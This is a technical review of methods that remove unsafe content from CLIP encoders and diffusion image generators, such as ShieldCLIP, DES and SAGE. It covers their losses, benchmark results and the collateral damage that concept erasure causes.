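### Identity terms among the harmful concepts

ViSUv2 expands ViSU's 20 categories to 28. To find the new ones, the team used CLIP to sort the 578 concepts into 30 clusters, took the eight clusters furthest from the existing categories, and named them with help from ChatGPT. The new categories are discrimination, extremist ideologies, slurs, body shaming, mental health issues, shocking content, vulgar humour and substance abuse.

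Distance in CLIP's embedding space is weak evidence that a category was missing. "Substance abuse" was one of the eight most distant clusters even though the old list already had "drug use". A more serious problem is that the "discrimination" cluster contains "LGBTQ+ individuals" as well as "homophobia" and "transphobia", so it groups people with the hatred directed at them.

The concepts come from CoPro, a dataset that *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) introduced for a prompt filter. The researchers made the list by giving a language model example terms and asking it for more like them. Their examples for hate included both slurs and the plain word "Jew".

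ShieldCLIP's training uses the concepts but not the category names. The language model that writes the captions is instructed to prefer offensive interpretations of a concept. For "LGBTQ+ individuals", this presumably produces hostile or sexualised captions. Training then moves these captions to the positions of everyday COCO captions that don't mention the group, so the encoder could learn to discard the identity along with the abuse. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of harm may carry social biases and marginalise some communities, but they report no test for this effect. A simple test would be to check whether the right photograph still ranks first for a harmless caption, such as one about two men at their wedding.

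### A rule for each combination

Let $t$ and $v$ be the real caption and photograph, and $\bar t$ and $\bar v$ the generated ones. As in Safe-CLIP's losses, $C$ is the contrastive loss, and $D$ is the negative average cosine similarity between paired embeddings.

Real pairs get the same preservation losses as in Safe-CLIP, with a weight of 0.1. The loss for a generated pair depends on its labels, and each loss term is averaged over only the pairs in the batch to which it applies.

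If both items are safe, training preserves them like a real pair:

$$0.1\,\big[D(T(\bar t),T_0(\bar t))+D(V(\bar v),V_0(\bar v))+C(T(\bar t),V_0(\bar v))+C(V(\bar v),T_0(\bar t))\big]$$

If both are unsafe, each moves towards its real counterpart, while a coherence term keeps the two matched to each other:

$$0.1\,\big[D(T(\bar t),T_0(t))+D(V(\bar v),V_0(v))\big]+0.25\,C(T(\bar t),V(\bar v))$$

If only the image is unsafe, the caption stays where it is. The image moves towards the real photograph and is also matched with the generated caption:

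$$0.1\,\big[D(T(\bar t),T_0(\bar t))+D(V(\bar v),V_0(v))\big]+0.25\,C(V(\bar v),T_0(\bar t))$$

If only the caption is unsafe, the roles are reversed:

$$0.1\,\big[D(T(\bar t),T_0(t))+D(V(\bar v),V_0(\bar v))\big]+0.25\,C(T(\bar t),V_0(\bar v))$$

The coherence term is the only one without a frozen target, because the embeddings of both its items have to change. ShieldCLIP also drops Safe-CLIP's contrastive redirection loss, which matched each unsafe image or text with its real counterpart in the other modality.

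### A fraud caption with a harmless office

Suppose a real photograph of a woman typing at a desk has the caption "A woman works at a desk with a laptop." The language model rewrites the caption as "A woman at a desk forges signatures on loan papers." The image generator then produces a picture of a woman writing at an office desk. The new caption describes a crime, but the picture doesn't show that the signatures are forged, so only the caption gets the unsafe label.

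| Item | Where Safe-CLIP moves it | Where ShieldCLIP moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud caption | Towards the laptop caption and the laptop photograph | Towards the laptop caption and the generated office image |
| Generated office image | Towards the laptop photograph and the laptop caption | Nowhere |

If the office image starts with a similarity of 0.80 to the laptop photograph, Safe-CLIP keeps training the encoder to raise that similarity towards 1. The encoder then stops representing the pen and papers, which were harmless, and the change in the shared weights can affect the embeddings of other pictures of people writing. ShieldCLIP's preservation loss only resists change to the image's embedding.

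The fraud caption now also has a better target, an office image with the same papers and desk but no visible fraud. This is close to what an ideal cleaning function would produce.

The contrastive term can still penalise good answers. Suppose the caption's similarity is 0.24 to the office image and 0.25 to a harmless picture of a bank counter from another pair in the batch. With $\tau=0.01$, the office image gets a probability of only 27%, so training pushes the caption away from the bank picture. This should happen less often than in Safe-CLIP, because the generator created the office image from this caption.

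### Unsafe images and search results

ShieldCLIP cut unsafe image generation much further than Safe-CLIP or SafeR-CLIP did. The table gives the percentage of images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged when each encoder supplied the text embeddings for Stable Diffusion v1.4 or its larger successor, SDXL.

| Text encoder | I2P, v1.4 | ViSUv2, v1.4 | I2P, SDXL | ViSUv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.1 | 25.4 | 33.6 | 33.4 |
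| Safe-CLIP | 21.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8 | 7.5 | not tested | not tested |
| DES | 3.9 | 1.1 | 16.3 | 5.3 |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

With v1.4, DES is nearly as good overall and slightly better on I2P's sexual prompts, at 1.0% against 1.8%. The SDXL comparison is unfair to DES, because SDXL has two text encoders and DES was available for only one of them, in a version that covered only sexual content.

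NudeNet and Q16 also labelled ShieldCLIP's training images, so the model might have learned to avoid only what these classifiers detect. To check this, Poppi and colleagues rescored the generated images with LlavaGuard, a moderation model they hadn't used for labelling. The unsafe share on I2P still fell from 24.8% to 1.8% with v1.4 and from 33.4% to 1.8% with SDXL, which is good evidence that the improvement is real.

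ShieldCLIP also reduced flagged images on prompts designed to get past safety measures. With v1.4, the share of images flagged fell from 40.0% to 1.1% on SneakyPrompt and from 62.5% to 0.0% on Ring-A-Bell. Both are existing collections of prompts, and the paper includes no attack tailored to ShieldCLIP.

For retrieval, the figures are the percentage of unsafe queries whose top result was unsafe.

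| Encoder | Caption to image, ViSUv2 | Caption to image, ViSU | Image to caption, ViSUv2 | Image to caption, ViSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 95.2 | 90.9 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 62.9 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| HySAC | 32.1 | 18.7 | 79.4 | 74.9 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 21.0 | 37.1 | 23.1 | 17.7 |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 22.6 |

ShieldCLIP has an advantage on ViSUv2 because it trained on that dataset, while the other models trained on ViSU. On ViSU, it still leads for caption queries, but by a smaller margin. For image queries, SafeR-CLIP performs about as well, and about one search in five still returns an unsafe caption. With real unsafe images from NudeNet, web addresses and SMID, ShieldCLIP returned unsafe results in less than 0.5% of searches for both caption and image queries. SafeR-CLIP matched this only for caption queries.

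These tests count any safe result as a success, even one unrelated to the query. They also leave out safe queries, which D'Incà and colleagues found to be Safe-CLIP's weak point. ShieldCLIP may have the same weakness, since it also moves unsafe images to safe positions.

As LLaVA's image encoder, ShieldCLIP improved only slightly on Safe-CLIP. It lowered the share of harmful descriptions of NudeNet images from 58.6% to 12.5%, compared with 14.6% for Safe-CLIP. On SMID the two were practically equal (2.5% and 2.3%). As with Safe-CLIP, some of the clean descriptions are false. In one example, LLaVA described an explicit photograph as a woman eating a hot dog.

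### New data or new training rule?

ShieldCLIP differs from Safe-CLIP in its data, losses and use of labels. Poppi and colleagues trained both methods on both datasets, and also trained a version of ShieldCLIP that treats every generated item as unsafe. All figures are percentages of unsafe results.

| Method and training data | Caption to image, ViSUv2 | Image to caption, ViSUv2 | Image to caption, ViSU | Image generation, I2P |
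|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP, ViSU | 62.9 | 71.2 | 57.7 | 21.8 |
| Safe-CLIP, ViSUv2 | 34.9 | 15.2 | 59.9 | 8.1 |
| ShieldCLIP, ViSU | 34.5 | 19.1 | 21.0 | 7.4 |
| ShieldCLIP, ViSUv2, all labelled unsafe | 14.1 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 6.7 |
| ShieldCLIP, ViSUv2 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 3.5 |

In image generation, training on ViSUv2 instead of ViSU cut the share of unsafe images from 21.8% to 8.1%. Adding the new losses lowered it to 6.7%, and adding the separate labels lowered it to 3.5%. But switching from Safe-CLIP to ShieldCLIP on ViSU also lowered it from 21.8% to 7.4%. Either change alone therefore achieves most of the reduction, and how much each seems to contribute depends on which is made first. ViSUv2 also differs from ViSU in several ways, including its concepts, language model, image generators and real photographs, so it is unclear from this experiment which of them helped.

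The labels made the largest difference to caption queries, where they cut unsafe results from 14.1% to 3.5%. Most of the reduction came from the labels on mixed pairs. When wholly safe pairs kept their "safe" labels but mixed pairs were treated as unsafe, the figure was still 11.8%. One possible reason that redirecting fewer items makes the model safer is that moving both harmless and harmful images gives the encoder no consistent visual sign of what to move.

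Safe-CLIP trained on ViSUv2 returned unsafe captions for 15.2% of that dataset's image queries, the best result, but for 59.9% of ViSU's images. ShieldCLIP's results are much more even across the two datasets.

Separate labels clearly improve safety, but the experiment doesn't test the other argument for them, that they protect harmless content and so preserve knowledge. It reports only unsafe results for these versions, with no classification accuracy or image quality.

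### What people preferred

Twenty people compared images made with ShieldCLIP and with three other methods, using prompts from the ViSUv2 test set. They made 400 comparisons for each method without knowing which method had produced each image. Poppi and colleagues split ties equally.

| Compared with | ShieldCLIP preferred for safety | ShieldCLIP preferred for keeping the prompt's content |
|---|---|---|
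| Safe-CLIP | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 88.6% | 73.8% |
| SafetyDPO, which retrains the generator | 89.8% | 77.9% |

Even allowing for ties, people must have chosen ShieldCLIP's image as the safer one in at least 76% of the comparisons with Safe-CLIP. This is surprising because the classifiers flagged only 6.1% of Safe-CLIP's images on ViSUv2 prompts, so most comparisons should have been between two acceptable images. Either the classifiers miss many unsafe images, in which case the rates in the tables above are too low, or people were reacting to milder differences than the classifiers measure.

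The second question was which image kept more of the prompt's meaning while remaining safe. This addresses the complaint that a safe generator might produce only meaningless pictures, but it doesn't measure how well the generator follows harmless prompts. The study also left out DES, the closest competitor.

### Costs to recognition and image quality

ShieldCLIP kept more of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy than the two earlier methods in the same test.

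| Dataset | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 64.0 |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | 63.6 | 54.2 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| Food-101 | 88.1 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| Caltech-101 | 74.8 | 64.4 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes) | 99.7 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Average | 80.2 | 73.4 | 77.1 | 78.6 |

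ShieldCLIP lost an average of 1.7 points, but on datasets where losses tend to be small. SafeR-CLIP lost 3.2 points on the same datasets and 14.1 points on the eleven in its own paper. Food-101 is the only dataset here that depends on fine distinctions between similar things, and ShieldCLIP lost 8.6 points on it. Tests on flowers, cars and aircraft would show whether that loss is typical of such tasks.

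Image quality fell more clearly. On COCO captions, FID rose from 14.7 to 17.8 with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and from 13.0 to 17.4 with SDXL. CLIP score fell by 0.011 with both. Safe-CLIP had a better FID with both generators (15.7 and 16.5), so ShieldCLIP is safer but lowers image quality more. SafeR-CLIP had a worse FID than either, at 25.4 with v1.4.

That trade-off depends on the loss weights. The team varied them, measuring safety on ViSUv2 and image quality on COCO with v1.4. The first three columns are percentages of unsafe results.

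| Emphasis in training | Caption to image | Image to caption | Generated images | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preservation | 18.9 | 34.5 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 0.258 |
| Medium preservation | 11.4 | 33.9 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 0.255 |
| Chosen setting | 3.5 | 20.8 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 0.255 |
| Medium redirection | 2.1 | 10.9 | 0.8 | 18.1 | 0.244 |
| Strong redirection | 1.5 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 19.6 | 0.241 |

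The best setting depends on the use. Someone who only generates images might prefer strong preservation, which nearly restores the original FID and still cuts unsafe images from 25.4% to 3.3%. In image search, that setting would return an unsafe top result for almost one in five unsafe queries.

FID and CLIP score may also miss part of the damage. In tests by Yousaf and colleagues, DES improved FID from 17.2 to 16.2 and lowered CLIP score by only 0.010, even though it scored lower on TIFA's detailed questions. ShieldCLIP lowered CLIP score by about the same amount. Safe-CLIP did much worse on such detailed tests. When prompted for two objects, the generator drew both only 9.2% of the time with Safe-CLIP, compared with 34.9% with the original encoder. Neither group ran these tests on ShieldCLIP, and Poppi and colleagues give no image-quality figures for DES, so it isn't clear whether DES or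 ShieldCLIP, the two safest encoders, does less damage to ordinary pictures.

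## Image generators: erasing sexual content and the losses that follow

ShieldCLIP changes only the text encoder of an image generator. Most other work on removing sexual content from generators targets the denoising network, which draws the picture. Removing sexual content is a form of concept erasure, which means changing a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a painter's style or a celebrity's face.

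The case for changing the model itself is strongest for generators that anyone can download, because a user who runs one at home can delete a filter. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) cites a study of 40.6 million images posted on Civitai, a platform for such generators. The share of images flagged as NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

### From prompt to image

During training, a diffusion model receives pictures mixed with random noise. If $x_0$ is the picture (in Stable Diffusion, a compressed version of it) and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the mixture at noise level $t$ is

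$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the picture is clean, and at $t=1$ only noise remains. The denoising network takes the mixture $x_t$ and the text encoder's vectors $c$ for the caption, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction, $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$.

To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step it estimates the clean picture, then mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before:

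$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t},\qquad x_{t'}=\alpha_{t'}\,\hat x_0+\sigma_{t'}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$$

Here $t'$ is a little smaller than $t$. Stable Diffusion commonly takes 50 such steps.

The prompt influences each step through the network's cross-attention layers. Every position in the picture produces a query vector, and two weight matrices turn every word's vector into a key and a value. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the queries, keys and values, and $d$ for their length, the layer computes

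$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

A position whose query matches the key for "dress" therefore receives mostly the value for "dress".

Finally, the sampler exaggerates the prompt's influence. It runs the network with the prompt and again with an empty prompt, and extrapolates from the difference. Writing $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the two predictions, it uses

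$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

with a guidance scale $s$ of about 7.5. Researchers have tried to erase concepts at every one of these points.

### Steering during sampling

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, changes only the guidance. It makes a third prediction, $\epsilon_u$, from a text that lists unsafe concepts, and subtracts the direction in which that text pulls:

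$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,\big[(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)-\mu\,(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)\big]$$

Suppose the difference $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing$ has a strength of 1.0 in a direction that represents a garden and 0.6 in one that represents nudity, while the unsafe text has strengths of 0.1 and 0.8 in the same directions. Subtracting $\mu=0.75$ times the unsafe strengths leaves 0.925 for the garden and 0 for nudity. If a harmless prompt had a strength of only 0.1 towards nudity, the same subtraction would overshoot to −0.5. The method therefore varies $\mu$ across the picture and sets it to zero where the prompt doesn't seem to lead towards unsafe content.

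### Changing the denoising network

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), also from 2023, builds a similar correction into the weights. A frozen copy of the model supplies the predictions on the right, and fine-tuning trains the new network to reproduce the result whenever it receives the unwanted concept $c$:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\ \to\ \epsilon_\varnothing-\eta\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

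If one number in the prediction is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for the concept, the target with $\eta=2$ is −0.4. The network learns to move its prediction away from the concept when the concept appears in a prompt.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, needs no gradual training at all. It rewrites the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention. Let $W_0$ be such a matrix, $c_i$ the vector of a text to erase, $c_i'$ the vector of a harmless replacement, and $c_j$ the vectors of texts to preserve. In its basic form, UCE looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

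$$\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i'\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so the answer comes from a single formula:

$$W=W_0\Big(\sum_i c_i'c_i^{\top}+\sum_j c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

With this formula, preserving a text similar to the erased one can increase the damage to texts that are on neither list. If the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the edit can satisfy both requirements exactly, but only by acting entirely on the part of the erased text's vector that the preserved one lacks, which has a length of 0.6. Any other text that points in that direction then changes 1.67 times as much as the erased text does. At a similarity of 0.95, the factor is 3.2.

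### Changing the text encoder

DES, which Ahn and Jung introduced in 2025, leaves the denoising network alone and fine-tunes the text encoder, as Safe-CLIP does. It trains each unsafe prompt towards a safe target chosen in advance, and the word "nudity" itself towards a neutral vector. For a harmless prompt with original embedding $s$ and new embedding $\tilde s$, the preservation loss is

$$\big(1-\cos(\tilde s,s)\big)+\big(1-\cos(\tilde s+\alpha\hat n,\ s)\big)$$

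where $\hat n$ is the direction of the embedding for "nudity". The left-hand term keeps the prompt where it was. The right-hand term is smallest when adding some nudity to the new embedding gives back the old one, which means that the new embedding has shifted slightly away from nudity. DES therefore moves harmless prompts on purpose, though only a little.

### How the methods hold up in recent tests

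Poppi and colleagues retested all four methods for the ShieldCLIP paper. The table gives the percentage of generated images that classifiers flagged, for all I2P prompts and for the sexual ones alone.

| Method | All prompts, v1.4 | Sexual prompts, v1.4 | All prompts, SDXL | Sexual prompts, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.1 | 24.1 | 33.6 | 17.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 11.8 | 5.4 | not reported | not reported |
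| ESD | 37.0 | 21.5 | 33.4 | 17.8 |
| UCE | 24.3 | 15.2 | 38.8 | 34.1 |
| DES | 3.9 | 1.0 | 16.3 | 6.6 |

ESD had little effect on either generator. Zheng and colleagues found a similarly small drop on sexual prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.4, from 34.7% to 31.2%.

UCE helped with v1.4, but on SDXL it raised the share of images flagged from 33.6% to 38.8% overall and doubled it on sexual prompts. On prompts from ViSUv2, the share rose from 33.4% to 50.0%. The edit may have pushed prompts towards something new that is also unsafe, or damaged the pictures so badly that the classifiers misread them. A method that works on one generator can do harm on its successor, so developers need to test each version separately.

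### What FID and CLIP score miss

In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (July 2026), Yousaf and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated the losses from erasure because nearly all of them measure those losses with FID, CLIP score or both.

FID ignores the prompt, so drawing two dogs instead of the requested three doesn't worsen the score as long as the dogs look real. CLIP score uses the prompt, but it reduces the text and the image to one vector each. The main subject dominates both vectors, and CLIP is poor at counting and at matching colours to objects. For images made with DES, the average CLIP score was about 0.30 in every prompt category, including food, where a more detailed test found a large loss.

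That test was TIFA, which breaks each prompt into questions. For "three golden retrievers", the questions might be whether there are dogs, what breed they are and how many there are. TIFA has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, two-thirds of them yes-or-no and the rest multiple choice. The team generated one picture per prompt and had a vision-language model, Qwen-3-32B, answer the questions. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

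They also used GenEval, whose 553 short prompts test whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number and colour. The last column below is the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity, averaged over five sets of prompts meant to elicit it. RECE repeats UCE's edit several times, MACE combines such an edit with low-rank updates, and AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the text encoder against prompts designed to defeat the erasure.

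| Method, on Stable Diffusion v1.4 | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | GenEval | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 67.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RECE | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 | 18.1 |
| MACE | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 | 7.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 | 0.4 |
| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 1.0 |

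DES had a better FID than the original model but lost 4.7 points on TIFA, with the largest drop on food. Safe Latent Diffusion and RECE scored higher than DES on TIFA but left much more nudity. MACE and AdvUnlearn left less nudity than Safe Latent Diffusion and RECE, but their TIFA scores fell sharply. Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP had the lowest TIFA scores of the methods tested, at 60.1 and 60.7.

FID and CLIP score did detect the damage from MACE and AdvUnlearn. The "illusion" applies mainly to milder losses, like those from DES, which developers comparing the best methods most need to measure accurately.

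TIFA results also depend on who runs the test. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 1.4 points for AdvUnlearn, compared with 13.2 here. For MACE, the two groups' results roughly agree, at 10.2 and 13.7 points. The two groups used slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap for AdvUnlearn.

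### Spread and neighbourhoods

Yousaf and colleagues trace the lost detail to the text encoder. In what they call semantic collapse, harmless prompts end up closer together and with different neighbours.

The embedding spread $S$ from the discussion of Safe-CLIP's forgetting has a simple meaning, because every embedding has length 1:

$$S=1-\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

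In other words, spread is one minus the average similarity of all pairs of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. The spread ratio $S_\theta/S_0$ is the edited encoder's spread divided by the original's. If the average similarity were 0.50 before training, DES's ratio of 0.80 would mean training raised it to 0.60.

To measure how well neighbourhoods survive, the team lists the $K$ prompts nearest to each prompt before and after training, and divides the number of prompts on both lists by the number on either:

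$$J_i=\frac{|N_i^{(0)}\cap N_i^{(\theta)}|}{|N_i^{(0)}\cup N_i^{(\theta)}|}$$

With $K=5$, a prompt that keeps three of its five neighbours scores 3/7, or 0.43, and one that keeps four scores 0.67. DES averaged 0.52.

For DES, the team then compared the prompt categories. Categories that kept fewer of their neighbours lost more on TIFA. The size of the loss had a correlation of −0.90 with $J$ and −0.86 with the spread ratio. Food did badly on both measures. Prompts about spatial relations kept more of their neighbours, and their TIFA score fell only slightly, from 52.9 to 51.7.

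### A loss that preserves the arrangement

The usual preservation loss checks each prompt separately. The two terms that the team adds to DES, in a method called SAGE, look at the prompts as a group. One penalises any loss of spread:

$$L_{\text{spread}}=\max(0,\ S_0-S_\theta)$$

The encoder is not penalised for spreading its prompts out more than before. When the researchers penalised changes in both directions, unsafe output rose from 1.1% to 2.4% in a smaller test, presumably because safety training needs some freedom to rearrange the prompts.

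The other term preserves similarities among neighbours. For each prompt, it takes the 15 nearest prompts in the original encoder and compares how similar those pairs are before and after. With the similarities rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one, written $\hat c$, the loss over the set of pairs $P$ is

$$L_{\text{local}}=1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\hat c_\theta(i,j)\,\hat c_0(i,j)$$

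The sum is an ordinary correlation coefficient, so the loss is zero when the old and new similarities rise and fall together perfectly.

Without modification, this term brought back some of the nudity, apparently because the original neighbourhoods contain traces of what the training is meant to remove. SAGE therefore adds the original embedding of "nudity" to each new embedding before computing the new similarities. In the smaller test, this step cut unsafe output from 4.3% to 1.1%.

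The full tests separate the two terms.

| Training | TIFA | CLIP score | FID | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| With the spread term | 74.5 | 26.2 | 15.7 | 1.1 |
| With the neighbour term | 76.0 | 26.2 | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| With both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 1.2 |

SAGE recovered 3.8 of the 4.7 points that DES lost, with almost no extra nudity. It also scored 59.8 on GenEval, one point below the original generator. On 100 long prompts averaging 66 words, it scored 53.0, compared with 56.1 for the original and 44.5 for DES.

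SAGE's gains look less complete in other settings. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, it lost 3.4 points on TIFA and still let through 12.2% of the unsafe prompts. When the team extended it from nudity to violence, hate and other categories, CLIP score fell to 24.9, and the team itself argues that CLIP score understates such losses. They also compared values of $K$ on prompts sampled from the evaluation sets. Unsafe output was 1.1% at $K=15$ but 3.3% at 20, 1.4% at 50 and 4.1% at 75. Because these rates follow no clear trend, the choice of 15 may be partly luck.

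### Does the collapse cause the loss?

The correlation of −0.90 is high, but it comes from TIFA's eleven categories and a single method. The categories aren't independent, since one prompt can have questions about food, colour and number. Something else could also cause both the loss of neighbours and the worse pictures. If safety training disturbs food prompts more than others, those prompts will lose neighbours and their pictures will get worse, even if the neighbours don't matter.

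AdvUnlearn preserved neighbourhoods almost as well as DES (0.50 against 0.52) but scored 8.5 points lower on TIFA, which weakens the case that neighbourhood preservation in particular explains TIFA scores. AdvUnlearn's lower spread ratio is more consistent with this gap.

SAGE provides much stronger evidence because it changes the arrangement deliberately, and each of its terms worked without the other. But both terms also keep the encoder closer to its original state overall, so strengthening the ordinary preservation loss might have had a similar effect. Training DES with several strengths of that loss and comparing the versions that let through equal amounts of nudity would show whether it does.

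Collapse can't explain every loss. MACE lost 13.7 points and RECE lost 1.5, and the team classifies both as methods that edit the denoising network. The damage from methods like these must arise after the text encoder has processed the prompt.

### Damage to related concepts

Erasing a concept does more collateral damage when its internal activations overlap heavily with those of related concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives this as a theorem and reports experiments that confirm it. The paper measured an overlap of between 0.77 and 0.89 for four kinds of animal, but only 0.27 for castles. Erasing one breed of dog should therefore make a generator much worse at drawing other breeds, while a generator could lose the ability to draw castles and still draw most other buildings.

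The overlap comes from the model's activations, not from similarity in meaning. Castles are also similar in meaning to other concepts, but the model represents them in separate regions. A developer therefore can't reliably predict from the meanings of words what an edit will damage.

Methods that erase one concept differ in how much they also erase others. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) used a method called CeFlune to remove Van Gogh's style, then tested five other artists and five everyday objects. The average erasure rate was 22.8% for the other artists and 3.0% for the objects. An older method, SAeUron, removed Van Gogh's style completely but also had a 100% erasure rate for the objects.

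Erasing a concept sometimes damages others that appear with it in pictures. When *HOSE* (2026) erased the tench, a freshwater fish, the generator also lost some ability to draw other classes, repetitive textures and watery backgrounds. In a related case, "cassette player" was difficult to erase because the model represents it much like other electronic devices.

Narrower edits seem to do less damage to the model. Mansi and colleagues change only the cross-attention weights that most affect how well a picture of the concept matches its prompt. They repeat the search for these weights after every training step, because the relevant weights shift as the model changes. Their method cut nudity on I2P from 17.9% to 0.1%, while the TIFA score fell only from 81.3 to 80.8. SalUn, which chooses its weights once at the start, scored 73.5 on TIFA. The two methods also use different training losses, so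 the repeated search may not explain the whole difference.

### Nudity and ordinary pictures of people

Ordinary pictures of people are the images most similar to nudes. A nude and a portrait of a dancer share skin, limbs and poses, and a swimmer may differ from a nude only by a small swimsuit. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that erasure guided by example pictures can suppress unrelated concepts with a similar shape or pose. If the examples are nudes, there is an obvious risk of also suppressing clothed people in similar poses.

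The difficulties with SAGE's neighbour term suggest that text encoders have a similar problem. The embeddings of harmless prompts can already point partly in the direction of "nudity", so preserving their exact arrangement preserves some of that association. DES's shift away from nudity presumably affects prompts about people more than prompts about furniture.

But the damage can be greater on prompts that aren't about people. DES lost 13.0 points on questions about food and only 4.7 on questions about activities, many of which presumably involve people. Food has little to do with nudity, so the result fits the finding that concepts can overlap inside a model without being related in meaning. A test limited to prompts about people would miss the largest losses.

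A generator can also score better on the standard safety measure by drawing fewer ordinary bodies. Using NudeNet, Yousaf and colleagues counted 613 exposed body parts in the original generator's pictures for I2P prompts. Bellies (127) and armpits (152) made up 46% of the total, though a picture of a runner in a vest or a family at the beach would also show them. A method can therefore improve its score considerably just by covering bellies and armpits with clothing. Mansi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by not counting bellies and feet.

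One way to preserve a model's ability to depict people is to make the training examples more precise. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each sexual prompt with a version of the same scene in which the person is dressed. For example, a topless woman in a garden becomes a woman in a summer dress in a garden. A small classifier, called a discriminator, is trained to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the vectors for individual words, while the text encoder is trained to make them indistinguishable. Since the woman and the garden appear in both versions, they don't help the discriminator, so this training puts little pressure on the encoder to change how it represents them. Another loss keeps the vectors for the dressed version close to their original values.

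The natural test would be to prompt the model for swimmers, dancers, nursing mothers and marble statues, and ask whether each picture matches its prompt. FID on everyday scenes is a poor measure of how well the model generates these subjects.

### Z-Erase and single-stream generators

Most of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022. Newer generators such as Z-Image have no cross-attention layers to edit. They are single-stream models, which join the text and image into one sequence and process it all with the same weights.

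Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, found that applying older fine-tuning methods directly to Z-Image Turbo made it produce noise. Training that suppresses a word also changes the weights that draw the picture. Their remedy applies the new low-rank weights $\Delta W$ only to the text part of the sequence:

$$H'_{\text{image}}=H_{\text{image}}W,\qquad H'_{\text{text}}=H_{\text{text}}(W+\Delta W)$$

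This stopped the collapse and let them run the older methods for comparison. The balance between erasure and preservation was still delicate, so they turned it into a constraint. Let $g_e$ and $g_p$ be the gradients of the erasure and preservation losses. Each step subtracts a multiple of some direction $d$ from the weights, and Z-Erase chooses the direction that solves

$$\max_d\ \ g_e\cdot d-\tfrac12\lVert d\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_p\cdot d\ge-\varepsilon$$

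The constraint limits how much a step may increase the preservation loss. The solution is

$$d=g_e+\lambda g_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{-g_e\cdot g_p-\varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right)$$

If the two aims don't conflict, $\lambda$ is zero and the step is pure erasure. Suppose instead that $g_e=(1,0)$, $g_p=(-0.6,0.8)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Then $\lambda=0.5$ and $d=(0.7,0.4)$. Erasure slows by 30%, but the preservation loss rises only a sixth as much as it would under pure erasure.

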